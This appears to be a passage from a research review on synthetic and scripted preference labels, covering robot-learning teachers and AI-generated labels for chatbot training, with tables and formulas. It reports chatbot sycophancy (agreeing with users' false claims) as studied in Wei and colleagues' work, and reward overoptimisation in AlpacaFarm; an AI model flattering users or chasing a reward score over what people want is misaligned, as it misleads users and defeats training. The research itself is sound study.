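On WildBench, the choice between the role-playing and fitted models made no significant difference in mathematics or coding and debugging. The largest gaps were in creative writing (12.9 points), role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2). Mathematical and coding tasks often have a right answer that doesn't depend on how the user behaves. The human study covered only writing, where a difference was most likely to appear, so its 58.1% should not be generalized to all chatbots.

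The fitted model, which simulates the user, may begin to respond unrealistically as the assistant changes during training and its conversations become less like the ones the model learned from. Suh and colleagues also expect the model to struggle in customer-service tests such as τ-bench, where it would have to follow long instructions. All the conversations they used were in English.

Real conversations can also be useful without a simulator. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant to write single replies at points in the recorded conversations. On WildBench, it met 61.0% of the requirements and roughly tied with the assistant trained with the fitted model, winning 49.3% of their comparisons. WildBench favours this method because it also tests single replies to recorded conversations. With simulated users, who can respond to the assistant, the assistant trained with the fitted model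 scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. The two assistants were not compared by people, so it is still unclear whether a developer with enough real conversations to fit a simulated user gains much by building one.

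## Programmed teachers that stand in for human judges

Suh and colleagues used language models to score their chatbots' conversations. Research on robots and games often uses a much simpler judge, a scripted teacher that compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour by adding up points. If the agent is a simulated robot learning to walk, for example, a reward function that programmers wrote for the task gives it points at every moment for moving forward and staying upright, and deducts some for wasted energy. The researchers hide these points from the agent, but the teacher uses them to label the pairs of clips that train the reward model.

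People could label the clips, but too slowly for many experiments. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used up to 80,000 labels for a single run of a hammering task. The two human teachers in *LEMUR* (2026) each gave 200 labels in under half an hour. At roughly that pace, one person would need about 200 hours to give 80,000 labels, and *RIME* ran five methods ten times each.

The hidden points also give researchers a known right answer, so they can check every label and measure how well the finished agent does the task. With a human teacher, nobody knows exactly what the teacher wants.

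### The B-Pref teachers

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, wrote one perfectly rational teacher and five that each have a human failing or habit. Let a clip have $H$ moments, and let $r_t^A$ be the points that clip A earns at moment $t$. The teachers use this total and this probability:

$$R_A = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^A \qquad\qquad P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta (R_A-R_B)}}$$

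This is the Bradley-Terry formula with two added settings. The discount $\gamma$ controls how much early moments count, and $\beta$ controls how reliably the teacher picks the clip with the higher total, from choosing at random when $\beta = 0$ to always picking that clip as $\beta$ approaches infinity.

| Teacher | What it does | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Always picks the higher total | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$ |
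| Noisy | Picks according to the probability above | $\beta = 1$ |
| Short-sighted | Gives later moments more weight | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| Skipping | Gives no label if both totals are below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ |
| Undecided | Declares a tie if the totals differ by less than $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ |
| Mistaken | Reverses the rational label with probability $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon = 0.1$ |

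The two thresholds rise as the agent improves, because each is a tenth of what the agent currently earns, on average, in a clip of that length. Because of the discount, the last ten moments of a 50-moment walking clip carry about two-thirds of the weight, and the first moment counts less than 1% as much as the last.

Suppose clip A earns one point more than clip B. With $\beta = 1$, the noisy teacher picks A 73% of the time. If the teacher also reverses 10% of its labels, it picks A with probability 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 68%. Lee and colleagues tested each habit separately, but their program can combine them:

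| A's lead in points | Noisy | Mistaken | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 90% | 52% |
| 1 | 73% | 90% | 68% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% | 89% |

The noisy teacher makes most of its errors on closely matched pairs, as a careful person might. The mistaken teacher gets obvious pairs wrong as often as close ones, like someone who presses the wrong key. The noisy teacher's accuracy also depends on the size of the task's rewards, so doubling every reward would make it more accurate even though the clips would look the same.

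Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the rational, skipping and undecided teachers, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones. With a four-legged robot, skipping or declaring a tie gave better results than perfect labels.

### One reward for everybody

All six B-Pref teachers start from the same reward, so they don't represent different preferences about how the robot should move. If 101 teachers that were each right 68% of the time voted on a pair, the majority would almost certainly be right, because their errors are independent. A vote among short-sighted teachers wouldn't help, because they all make the same error in applying the shared reward.

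People can want different things. In *LEMUR*, one teacher labelled clips of a running robot to make it fast, and the other to make it calm and economical. The first teacher's labels produced long, bounding strides, and the second's produced a low crouch that covered less ground. The teachers were the researchers, who had assigned themselves these goals, so the experiment doesn't measure how much people differ when nobody gives them a goal. But changing $\epsilon$ or $\beta$ would not make a teacher that rewards speed reward calm instead.

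A programmer can write a separate formula for each imaginary user. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses several scripted users with different preferences and adapts B-Pref's errors to them. This restores some variation between people, but only in the preferences the programmer thought of.

### The ant in the maze

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) compared scripted and human labels directly. They labelled pairs of three-second clips themselves: 100 pairs for each medium-sized maze task, 1,000 for each large one, and 100 or 500 for each task with a walking robot, a hopping robot or a robot arm. They then trained three reward models separately on these labels and on labels from a perfectly rational script. The simplest model scores each moment separately, the second has a memory of earlier moments, and the third, the Preference Transformer,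 also learns which moments matter most.

| Tasks | Reward model | Scripted teacher | Human teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Simple | 26.3 | 20.2 |
| | With memory | 39.0 | 24.3 |
| | Preference Transformer | 50.0 | 49.3 |
| Walking and hopping | Simple | 79.6 | 62.4 |
| | With memory | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| | Preference Transformer | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Simple | 77.3 | 72.8 |
| | With memory | 73.4 | 68.7 |
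| | Preference Transformer | 77.6 | 74.7 |

(A score of 100 means expert performance, or success in every attempt for the arm.)

The two older models did better with scripted labels than with human ones, especially on the relatively easy walking and hopping tasks. On those tasks, a developer who used only scripted labels would have chosen the model with memory, but with human labels the Preference Transformer led by almost 13 points. Much of the reversal comes from one set of hopping data on which scores varied widely between runs, so the scripted ranking might change if the experiment were repeated.

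In the maze task, a four-legged robot called the "ant" has to reach a goal, and two pairs of clips show why the human and scripted labels differed. In the first pair, the human teacher considered the direction the ant was heading, which the script did not account for. In the second, the script picked the clip in which the ant was closer to the goal but had flipped over, while the human teacher picked the other clip. Kim and colleagues found high rates of disagreement between human and scripted teachers in all their tasks and warn that tests with scripted teachers can be misleading.

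The human labels also followed a written rule, but a more complete one. Kim and colleagues instructed the teacher to mark down an ant that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was nearer the goal than the other ant. A programmer could have added terms for direction and falls to the script. The reward lacked them because nobody had written them in, which is also why Synthea's blood-pressure module lacked recovery.

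The scoring favours agents trained on scripted labels, because Kim and colleagues measured every agent by the task's own reward, the same formula that produced those labels. An agent that learned from people to stay upright scores no higher for it unless the reward includes staying upright. Han's word list was similarly biased towards sentences made with its own forms. Kim and colleagues also asked human judges to compare finished agents. The judges preferred those trained with the Preference Transformer, but they didn't compare agents trained on human labels with agents trained on scripted ones.

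### A harder teacher than people

A scripted teacher isn't always easier to learn from than human judges. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained agents on 100 to 500 human labels per task. They took some of the labels from Kim and colleagues and made the rest themselves. Their method skips the reward model and moves the agent's behaviour directly towards the preferred clips. They compared it with the Preference Transformer combined with each of two standard learning methods, IQL and CQL.

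An and colleagues compared three methods on six running, walking and hopping datasets. With human labels, the average scores were 78.8 for the direct method, 67.8 for the Preference Transformer with IQL and 62.2 for the Preference Transformer with CQL. With scripted labels, the first two scored about the same, but the CQL version scored much lower. They conclude that researchers should not treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable. The result also means that a method's score with a perfect script is not an upper limit on its score with human labels.

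An and colleagues left out the maze because its software has a serious bug. Each attempt in the recorded data has a new random goal, while the test always uses the same goal. When they fixed this, IQL's score with the true reward fell from 62.0 to 1.5 on one of the medium mazes. The bug doesn't affect Kim and colleagues' examples of disagreement about individual clips, but it makes their maze scores hard to interpret.

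Repeating an experiment can also change a score as much as changing the teacher does. On one hopping dataset, Kim and colleagues reported a score of 84.5 for the Preference Transformer with IQL, but An and colleagues got 59.7 with the same method and the same 500 human labels, and their scores varied much more between runs.

A larger comparison found small differences in most cases and a few very large ones. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, paid about 100 people with no experience of robotics research to label clips for 30 tasks. These are the average scores on nine walking, hopping and running datasets, for three learning methods:

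| Learning method | Reward model | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Simple | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL | Transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | Simple | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| CQL | Transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | Simple | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| TD3BC | Transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 |

The choice of teacher hardly mattered with IQL. With TD3BC, the simple reward model beat the transformer by 11 points when the teacher was a script, but the transformer led by 20 when the teacher was a crowd, much as in Kim and colleagues' results. Whether a script can stand in for people therefore depends on the learning method as well as the task.

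In five Atari games, with 2,000 labelled pairs each, agents trained on crowd labels outscored those trained on scripted labels every time. The lead was tiny in three games, but the scores were 33.5 against 3.0 in Breakout and about 11,300 against 8,200 in Qbert. In three driving tasks, the agents trained on crowd labels succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the others. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people judge a clip as a whole, while a script that adds up points is short-sighted. Kim and colleagues also describe one of their script's choices as short-sighted, whereas B-Pref treats short-sightedness as a human failing.

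Yuan and colleagues' crowd was more uniform than most. They gave each worker five examples with an expert's explanations, and discarded work that agreed too rarely with a small set of expert labels. In one driving task, these steps brought agreement with the experts to 98%. The steps probably removed many careless labels, but they would also have removed the labels of anyone who consistently preferred a different style of driving.

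A small average difference between scripted and human labels can hide a large drop on one dataset. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones over seven datasets. The two walking datasets account for the whole gap. The score on one of them fell from 108.1 to 90.8, while scores on the other five datasets hardly changed. For four of the seven datasets, the human labels came from only four people.

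### Errors or other opinions

People contradict the reward far more often than B-Pref's mistaken teacher, which does so 10% of the time. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to label 100 pairs of clips, telling them only that the goal was to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward that experts had written for backflips. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 60% and 55% of human labels contradicted the reward in two tasks where a robot hand turns a pen.

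That paper calls these contradictions noise, but random labels would contradict the reward only about 50% of the time. The 60% could be due to chance, given the small number of labels, or people could have been judging something the reward leaves out. On the same two tasks, An and colleagues' direct method averaged 75.7 with human labels, while the better of two methods that learned from the true reward averaged 52.6. This would be surprising if human labels for these tasks were worthless, though the method may have learned much of what it needed from the recorded movements.

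*Residual Reward Models* (2025) has clearer evidence that people reject the reward on purpose. Its five volunteers saw each clip's total reward on the screen, as a guide for close calls. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Seeing the totals probably made the volunteers agree with the reward more often than they otherwise would have.

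Labels also depend on what people think the robot can do, as a human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found. For example, a person might approve of a shortcut along a ledge for a robot that seems agile but prefer the long way round for one that seems clumsy. A scripted teacher would give both robots' clips the same label if the clips earned the same points.

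Researchers can also narrow the gap between programmed teachers and human judges by training people to judge as a formula does. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tried this with two formulas. The first adds up the reward within a clip, as B-Pref's teachers do, and the second measures how far each action falls short of the best one available. Reward functions learned from the labels of people trained on the second formula led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from untrained people's labels. Training people on the first formula gave comparatively poor results. The formula that programmed teachers usually follow may therefore not be the best one to teach people, even when they can learn it.

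### Changing one error at a time

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps none of their teachers exactly models a person, but they argue that changing one habit at a time isolates its effect. If an agent does worse with the mistaken teacher than with the rational one, the cause must be either the reversed labels or chance. Kim and colleagues' experiment can't isolate effects this way, because their human labels differed from the script's in several ways at once.

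This defence is sound within the simulation. Cheng and colleagues used simulated teachers to measure how well their method, RIME, handles reversed labels. RIME ignores or reverses labels that fit badly with what the reward model has learned so far. With 500 labels, a walking robot scored 909 when 10% were wrong, 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. Nobody could have run this comparison with human teachers, because experimenters can't choose how often people make mistakes.

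But these figures apply to labels reversed at random. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the error rate fixed and changed which labels were wrong. These are RIME's scores with 30% of labels reversed:

| Where the errors fall | Walker | Cheetah | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
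| On clips with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| On clips that the reward model rates almost equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| On a mixture of these two | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Errors that depended on the clips harmed the walker less than random errors did, but harmed the other two robots more. At an error rate of 10%, the clip-dependent errors did more harm in 20 of 24 comparisons, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The effect of a given error rate therefore depends on the kind of error and the robot, so a researcher can't measure it once with random reversals and apply the result to people.

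The students' backflip labels are further evidence of this. RIME taught the robot to do consecutive backflips from 100 labels, nearly 40% of which contradicted the expert reward, even though randomly reversing 30% of labels had almost halved its walking score. The tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, but the students' "errors" were probably less harmful than random ones would have been. Cheng and colleagues say that the difference between B-Pref's errors and real ones needs more study.

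Methods developed with one kind of error can also become specialised in it. Li and colleagues compared RIME with three methods that have no step for finding wrong labels. When the errors depended on the clips, RIME was the best of the four in only 6% of cases for the cheetah, 37% for the walker and 44% for the four-legged robot.

Li and colleagues also guessed at the errors they programmed, and they call for studies of how often people make them. They tested language models that can interpret images, which were the only teachers whose errors nobody had programmed. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the smallest model mislabelled 46% of pairs, mostly ones that looked alike. An agent trained on its labels still learned to balance fairly well, scoring −201 (higher is better). When the same share of labels was reversed at random, the agent failed completely and scored −2,237. In a harder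 task, where a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, even the largest model mislabelled 30% of pairs, and no agent learned to do it.

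## Synthetic preferences in the training of language models

Robotics researchers write their scripted teachers as formulas. Chatbot developers more often write rules in ordinary sentences and have a language model apply them, because nobody has a formula for which of two replies to a grieving person is kinder. The model supplies the label, but people still decide what it should look for. Their rules enter the training data in several ways:

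| Written rule | What goes in | What label comes out | Human differences that drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for an AI judge | About ten sentences and two answers to a harmful request | The better answer according to a principle | Different ideas of what is harmful |
| Scoring rule | An answer and a list of qualities | A score, and the higher of two scores wins | Different weights on the qualities |
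| Template against flattery | A claim and a user who agrees or disagrees with it | The correct verdict, whatever the user thinks | Ways of stating and defending an opinion |
| User types | A few traits and two answers | The answer such a user would choose | Tastes that the traits don't cover |

### Ten principles and one judge

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to be harmless without any human labels for harm. They wrote roughly ten principles, which they called a constitution. The chatbot had been trained only to be helpful, and would readily explain how to hack into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers used a program to prompt it to criticise its answer according to a randomly drawn principle and then rewrite the answer. They repeated this several times, drawing a principle at random each time, and then trained the chatbot further on the final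 versions.

Bai and colleagues then made preference pairs. The chatbot wrote two answers to a harmful request, and a language model answered a multiple-choice question about which was better according to a principle. They trained a reward model on these labels and human labels for helpfulness, then used that model to train the chatbot.

Crowdworkers preferred the new chatbot to older ones trained on human labels for harm, perhaps partly because the instructions had changed. The crowdworkers who labelled the earlier data had rewarded evasive answers, but Bai and colleagues told the later ones to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Only the new chatbot had been trained for that goal.

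People disagree about what is harmful. A nurse and a worried parent might judge an answer about drug doses differently, and if both had labelled it, the data would include their disagreement. With a constitution, one model judges every case by its own reading of a few written principles. Drawing the principles at random changes the criterion from one rewrite to the next, but it doesn't simulate different people who each apply a consistent criterion.

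Bai and colleagues still have a good argument for the method. Ten sentences are few enough for anyone to read and dispute, unlike tens of thousands of human labels, which nobody can read and summarize. The researchers say they chose their sentences in a "fairly ad hoc" way and that a larger group of people should redevelop them.

### Scores and weights

An AI judge can also score each answer separately. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that, on tests of summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, labels made by comparing two scores matched human labels more often than the judge's direct choices between answers did. Singh and colleagues, who were imitating individual users, found rubric scores "noisy and inaccurate" and used direct choices instead. The tasks differed enough that both findings could be right.

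A rubric with fixed weights can also misrepresent people who weigh the criteria differently, even if the judge applies it perfectly. Suppose answer A scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, and answer B scores 6 and 9. Someone who gives accuracy 80% of the weight prefers A, by 7.2 to 6.6. Someone who agrees with all of these scores but weighs the two criteria equally prefers B, by 7.5 to 6.

Real readers seem to differ in this way. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared texts on several qualities and then chose a favourite. Two relied mainly on how engaging and authentic a text was, while another two weighed many qualities. For six of the seven, the overall choice closely followed at least one quality, which would not happen if they were choosing at random. Seven people are too few to say which types of reader exist.

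### A template against flattery

Chatbots tend to agree with whatever the user has just said, a fault known as sycophancy. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried to remove it with a single template. They took labelled examples from 17 public datasets and turned each into a true or false claim, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then put the claim into a message from an invented professor of linguistics. In one example, 69-year-old Daniel Acevedo of Stanford disagrees with the claim, and the correct reply is to agree with the claim anyway.

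The program varied the name, age, universities and opinion. The researchers also removed every claim that the model got wrong when no opinion was attached. If a model can't correctly label a claim as true or false, it can't learn from that claim that truth is independent of the user, and would learn only to agree or disagree at random. Without this filtering, a model with 62 billion parameters behaved erratically after training.

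Before the training, the models rejected sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 until a user endorsed them, and then they agreed. Afterwards, the three larger models rejected such sums almost every time, even when a user endorsed them. The smallest began agreeing with every wrong sum, perhaps because it had been guessing all along, so the filter picked the wrong claims to remove. All four models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions of opinion, which the training data did not include.

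The test sums had much the same form as the training examples, in which a professor gives his name and says he agrees with the claim. Real users also hint, argue back and repeat their questions, and the template includes none of this. The opinion questions were a stricter test because they came from an earlier study, and the improvement on them was smaller.

Still, this is one of the safer uses of handwritten rules, because the right label doesn't depend on who is asking. A template that taught a chatbot to ignore the user when choosing how long an answer should be would make the chatbot worse, because the right length does depend on the user.

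### Sixty per cent and forty per cent

Most methods of reward learning treat disagreement between people as error around one true preference, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out. Suppose 60% of people choose answer A over answer B with probability 0.9, and the other 40% choose A with probability 0.1. The share of labels for A, and the difference in reward that the Bradley-Terry formula infers from it, are:

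$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.58}{0.42} \approx 0.32$$

A single reward model therefore learns a weak overall preference for A, although nobody's preference is weak. The difference is 2.2 for the larger group and −2.2 for the smaller one.

One label per person can't distinguish these groups from a population in which everyone chooses A 58% of the time, but a second label from each person can:

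| | Two groups | Everyone at 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for A | 58% | 58% |
| Same person gives the same label twice | 82% | 51% |

Collecting labels from more people only makes the 58% estimate more precise. Taking a majority vote first is worse, because a majority of 101 randomly chosen people would pick A about 95% of the time. A reward model trained on such votes would learn a reward difference of about 2.9, which is larger than anyone's actual preference.

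*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. That rate is much closer to the 18% in the two-group example than to the 49% in the other example. Consistency alone doesn't prove that people differ, since everyone could consistently choose the same answer. But when people are consistent and still disagree with each other, carelessness can't be the main explanation. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) also cites studies that trace most disagreement to systematic causes, such as ambiguity and context.

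Experts also disagree with one another, as psychiatrists did when they rated a chatbot's replies about mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). When they rated how well the replies handled boundaries, only about 9% of the variation in ratings came from the replies rather than the raters (an intraclass correlation of 0.087). They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The paper attributes the disagreement to different professional frameworks and warns that an average of the ratings matches no psychiatrist's judgment.

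A developer can't recover these differences just by recording each person's age, gender and country. Xu and Jurgens report that such traits help to explain judgments of hate speech and toxicity but often don't help to explain judgments of sentiment or word similarity. For offensiveness, moral values mattered more than where people came from. Collecting varied opinions is also not enough if a developer then trains the chatbot towards a single answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) criticises this practice even in some methods meant to respect diversity.

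### Thirteen annotators and a random number

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, an early simulator of human preference labels, as a cheap way to develop training methods. They deliberately added disagreement so that the synthetic labels would cause the same difficulties as human ones. They created 13 simulated annotators by using different language models, prompts and examples, and for training they also reversed 25% of the labels at random. A thousand labels cost $6, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers charged.

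Without the reversals, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. A single GPT-4 prompt did about as well, but its labels were too consistent. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one label differed from the majority of three labels from the same source. The rate was 35% for people, 43% for the 13 annotators with reversals and 10% for the single prompt.

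When people supplied the labels, training improved the chatbot up to a point, after which its reward score kept rising while people liked its answers less. The extra inconsistency helped the 13 annotators reproduce this decline, which the single prompt failed to do. A developer who relied on the single prompt would have kept training too long.

The simulator ranked training methods and existing chatbots in almost the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 for only the models the researchers had trained. The best settings transferred less well. For example, the setting that controls how strongly training holds a chatbot to its original behaviour had a different suitable range with human feedback, partly because the reward models produced scores on a different scale. A developer could therefore choose a method in the simulator but would have to tune it again with human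 labels.

Dubois and colleagues also asked people to judge chatbots trained on the synthetic labels. The win rates are against an older OpenAI model:

| Source of the preference labels | Win rate judged by people |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| 13 annotators with reversals | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| People | 55% |

The single prompt recovered 55% of the benefit of human labels, while the more realistic annotators recovered none. Their errors helped show how a method would behave with people, but training the chatbot on them did not improve it.

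Randomly reversing labels adds errors but not differences in preference, as with B-Pref's mistaken teacher. If an annotator always prefers A and 42% of the labels are reversed, 58% of the labels favor A, the same share as with the two groups. Dubois and colleagues tested 34 crowdworkers and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time, so their human labels were also less varied than they might have been.

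### AI and human labels since then

AI judges still match people much better on some subjects than on others. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs for which people had picked a clear winner:

| Subject | Public model | Proprietary model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 57% | 74% |
| Mathematics | 71% | 88% |
| Miscellaneous | 66% | 72% |
| General | 60% | 74% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the public model was barely useful for coding. Leaving out ties probably made the task easier for both.

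*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared people's ratings of answers to open-ended questions with those of 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. The automatic ratings followed the human average less closely when the answers were of similar quality or the annotators disagreed. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since any judge's ratings will correlate less with people's when there is little difference to detect. But these are also the cases that personal taste decides, so a developer who wants to learn about taste should trust synthetic labels least there.

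Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured how many people it takes to get a dependable rating. They had 94 people rate pairs of chatbot responses from 100 conversations, either as text or as synthetic speech. The reliability of one person's rating of a text, $\rho$, was only 0.24. The reliability of an average over $k$ people is:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

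With about nine people, reliability rises to 0.74, but this is the reliability of their average taste. The formula counts lasting differences between raters as error, along with accidental clicks, and averaging removes both.

Synthetic ratings were good at predicting where people would agree. When GPT-4o gave two responses very different ratings, one person's ratings favored the same response as the whole panel's on 76% to 78% of prompts. When its ratings were closest, the figure was 49% to 52%. Developers could therefore spend less on pairs it rates very differently and ask more people about the others. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a small set of human labels to correct a larger synthetic set.

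GPT-4o also rated text responses about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale than the people who had held the original conversations, while the new human readers differed from those people by less than half a point. If the excess is the same for every response, it doesn't affect comparisons between two responses, but it would distort any rule that accepts responses above a fixed score.

Whether people read or heard the responses also affected their choices. The reading and listening panels preferred the same response in only 53 of the 100 conversations. A label collected from readers may therefore be a poor guide to what the same people would want from a voice assistant.

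*Judging with Confidence* trains AI judges to predict the whole spread of opinions instead of one winner. This is hard for models without such training. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites work by Ni and colleagues in which language models generally struggled to predict human disagreement.

### Giving the judge a persona

Another approach is to tell the judge whom to imitate. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Llama 2 descriptions based on what was known about real annotators. The model then labelled tweets about Brexit for hate speech and conversations with chatbots for abuse. The table shows agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The personas have a range of scores because agreement varied with how much randomness the researchers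 allowed in the model's output.

| | Real annotators | Individual personas |
|---|---|---|
| Brexit tweets | 0.35 | 0.58 to 0.81 |
| Abusive conversations | 0.65 | 0.60 to 0.91 |

The personas mostly agreed with each other more than the people did, and changing a persona's description often did not produce a different kind of annotator. For the abusive conversations, seven of the eight real annotators were most similar to one persona, Olivia, and the eighth was most similar to Sophia. None was most similar to any of the other six personas. For the tweets, a persona described as a male Muslim migrant matched two annotators from the comparison group of researchers with Western backgrounds.

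Llama 2 is now an old model, and a newer one might follow the descriptions better. The descriptions also had little detail. Two women of the same age and nationality can disagree about whether a tweet is hateful, and a short list of traits isn't enough to determine which of them the model should imitate.

### Fifteen hundred invented users

Singh and colleagues put more work into the descriptions. For the main experiment with their method, FSPO, they combined ages, places and genders and had a language model write 30 personas for each combination, or 1,500 in all. They took the idea of varying the users widely from domain randomization in robotics, and applied it to the answers as well. For a question about learning to cook, a model first listed possible viewpoints, such as watching videos or taking a class, and then wrote an answer from each. When several models wrote answers this way, the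 average similarity between answers fell from 0.94 to 0.71, where 1 means identical.

Variety alone would have produced users with inconsistent preferences. If a user's description omits diet, the judge may choose a vegan cake for that user in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. To prevent this, whenever a description didn't determine a choice, a model picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description so that later choices would be consistent with it.

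The researchers measured the effect with entropy, which is highest when a user is equally likely to choose either answer. For a user who chooses one of them with probability $p$, it is:

$$H = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

It fell from 0.64 to 0.13, which is like replacing a user who splits 66 to 34 with one who splits 97 to 3. The second user would give contradictory answers about 6% of the time. In a study that Xu and Jurgens cite, real annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time, though on other tasks. The invented users were therefore probably more consistent than real people. This may have helped, since AlpacaFarm's consistent judge was much better for training.

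This gives each user lasting habits, which the toy dialect generator could not do. But because a model filled the gaps at random, a user's tastes may not be related in the way they are in real people. A user's love of steakhouses, for example, might have nothing to do with their views on camping or cars.

### Eighty-four types of user

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, used much simpler people. They chose seven attributes, such as a preference for long or short answers, and gave each user two of them. There are 21 ways to choose two attributes and four ways to set them, which makes 84 types of user. Their method, PReF, learns a few basic reward functions $\phi_j$ from these users' synthetic choices and describes any new user $i$ by how much weight $\lambda_{ij}$ they put on each:

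$$r_i(\text{answer}) = \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\,\phi_j(\text{answer})$$

A fixed rubric effectively gives every user the same weights. PReF estimates a new user's weights from 10 to 20 choices between pairs of responses, selecting the pairs that will reveal the most about those weights. For someone who likes short, formal answers, it would soon assign large weights to brevity and formality.

Both teams then tested their systems on real people. Each person first made some choices so that the system could adapt to them, and then compared personalized answers with ordinary ones without knowing which was which.

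| Method | People in the study | Win rate with synthetic users | Win rate with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSPO | 50 | 82.6% | 68.2% |
| PReF | 28 | 83% to 85% | 67% |

These results are encouraging because systems trained on synthetic preferences still learned something that strangers liked. PReF's ordinary answers came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained on human preferences. In both cases, the lead over an even split was about half as large with people as with synthetic users, so the synthetic score poorly predicted the size of the benefit. PReF's result is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 57% to 77%.

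Some of FSPO's advantage may be unrelated to individual taste. In the synthetic test, a model trained with an ordinary preference method, apparently without examples from each user, beat the starting model 72.4% of the time. The researchers didn't test that model on people, but they did test one that had learned by imitating the varied answers, and FSPO beat it 72.3% of the time. Neither team trained a comparison system on real people's preferences, so there is no recovery rate for either method.

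### What the invented users don't disagree about

Singh and colleagues deliberately left disputes about values out of their main experiments. They asked about topics such as travel, where a chatbot that panders to its user does little harm. They warn that the same method could create echo chambers in politics. They also regenerated data when the invented users disagreed too much, so that the model could apply what it learned from one user to others. The method also showed a benefit in a separate check on PRISM, a collection of real people's preferences that includes value-laden conversations.

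The two-trait users in PReF have the same limitation for a different reason. A simulated user who likes short answers likes them on every subject. In the survey data from Ahn and colleagues, most of the stable differences between people were specific to particular questions. A person might well want a short recipe but a long explanation of a diagnosis. Shenfeld and colleagues relied on role-played users because existing datasets rarely include several people's choices between the same two answers, and they call for a large dataset that does.

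Differences in style are also easy to satisfy, because a chatbot can give long answers to one user and short answers to another. But when users disagree about whether an answer would harm somebody else, giving each the answer they prefer doesn't resolve the disagreement.

### Answers too similar to choose between

Even real people can't reveal their values if the answers they choose from are nearly identical. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model writes four secular replies, the labels can't show which people wanted a faith-based one.

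The reason follows from PReF's formula. Suppose a religious user puts a weight of 2 on how religious an answer is, and a secular user puts −2.

| Religious content of the two answers | Religious user chooses the more religious one | Secular user chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 55% | 45% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |

The weights have no effect in the last row, so they cannot be inferred from any number of labels. Preference data can only record preferences among the candidate answers, much as a dialect generator can only produce features in its inventory.

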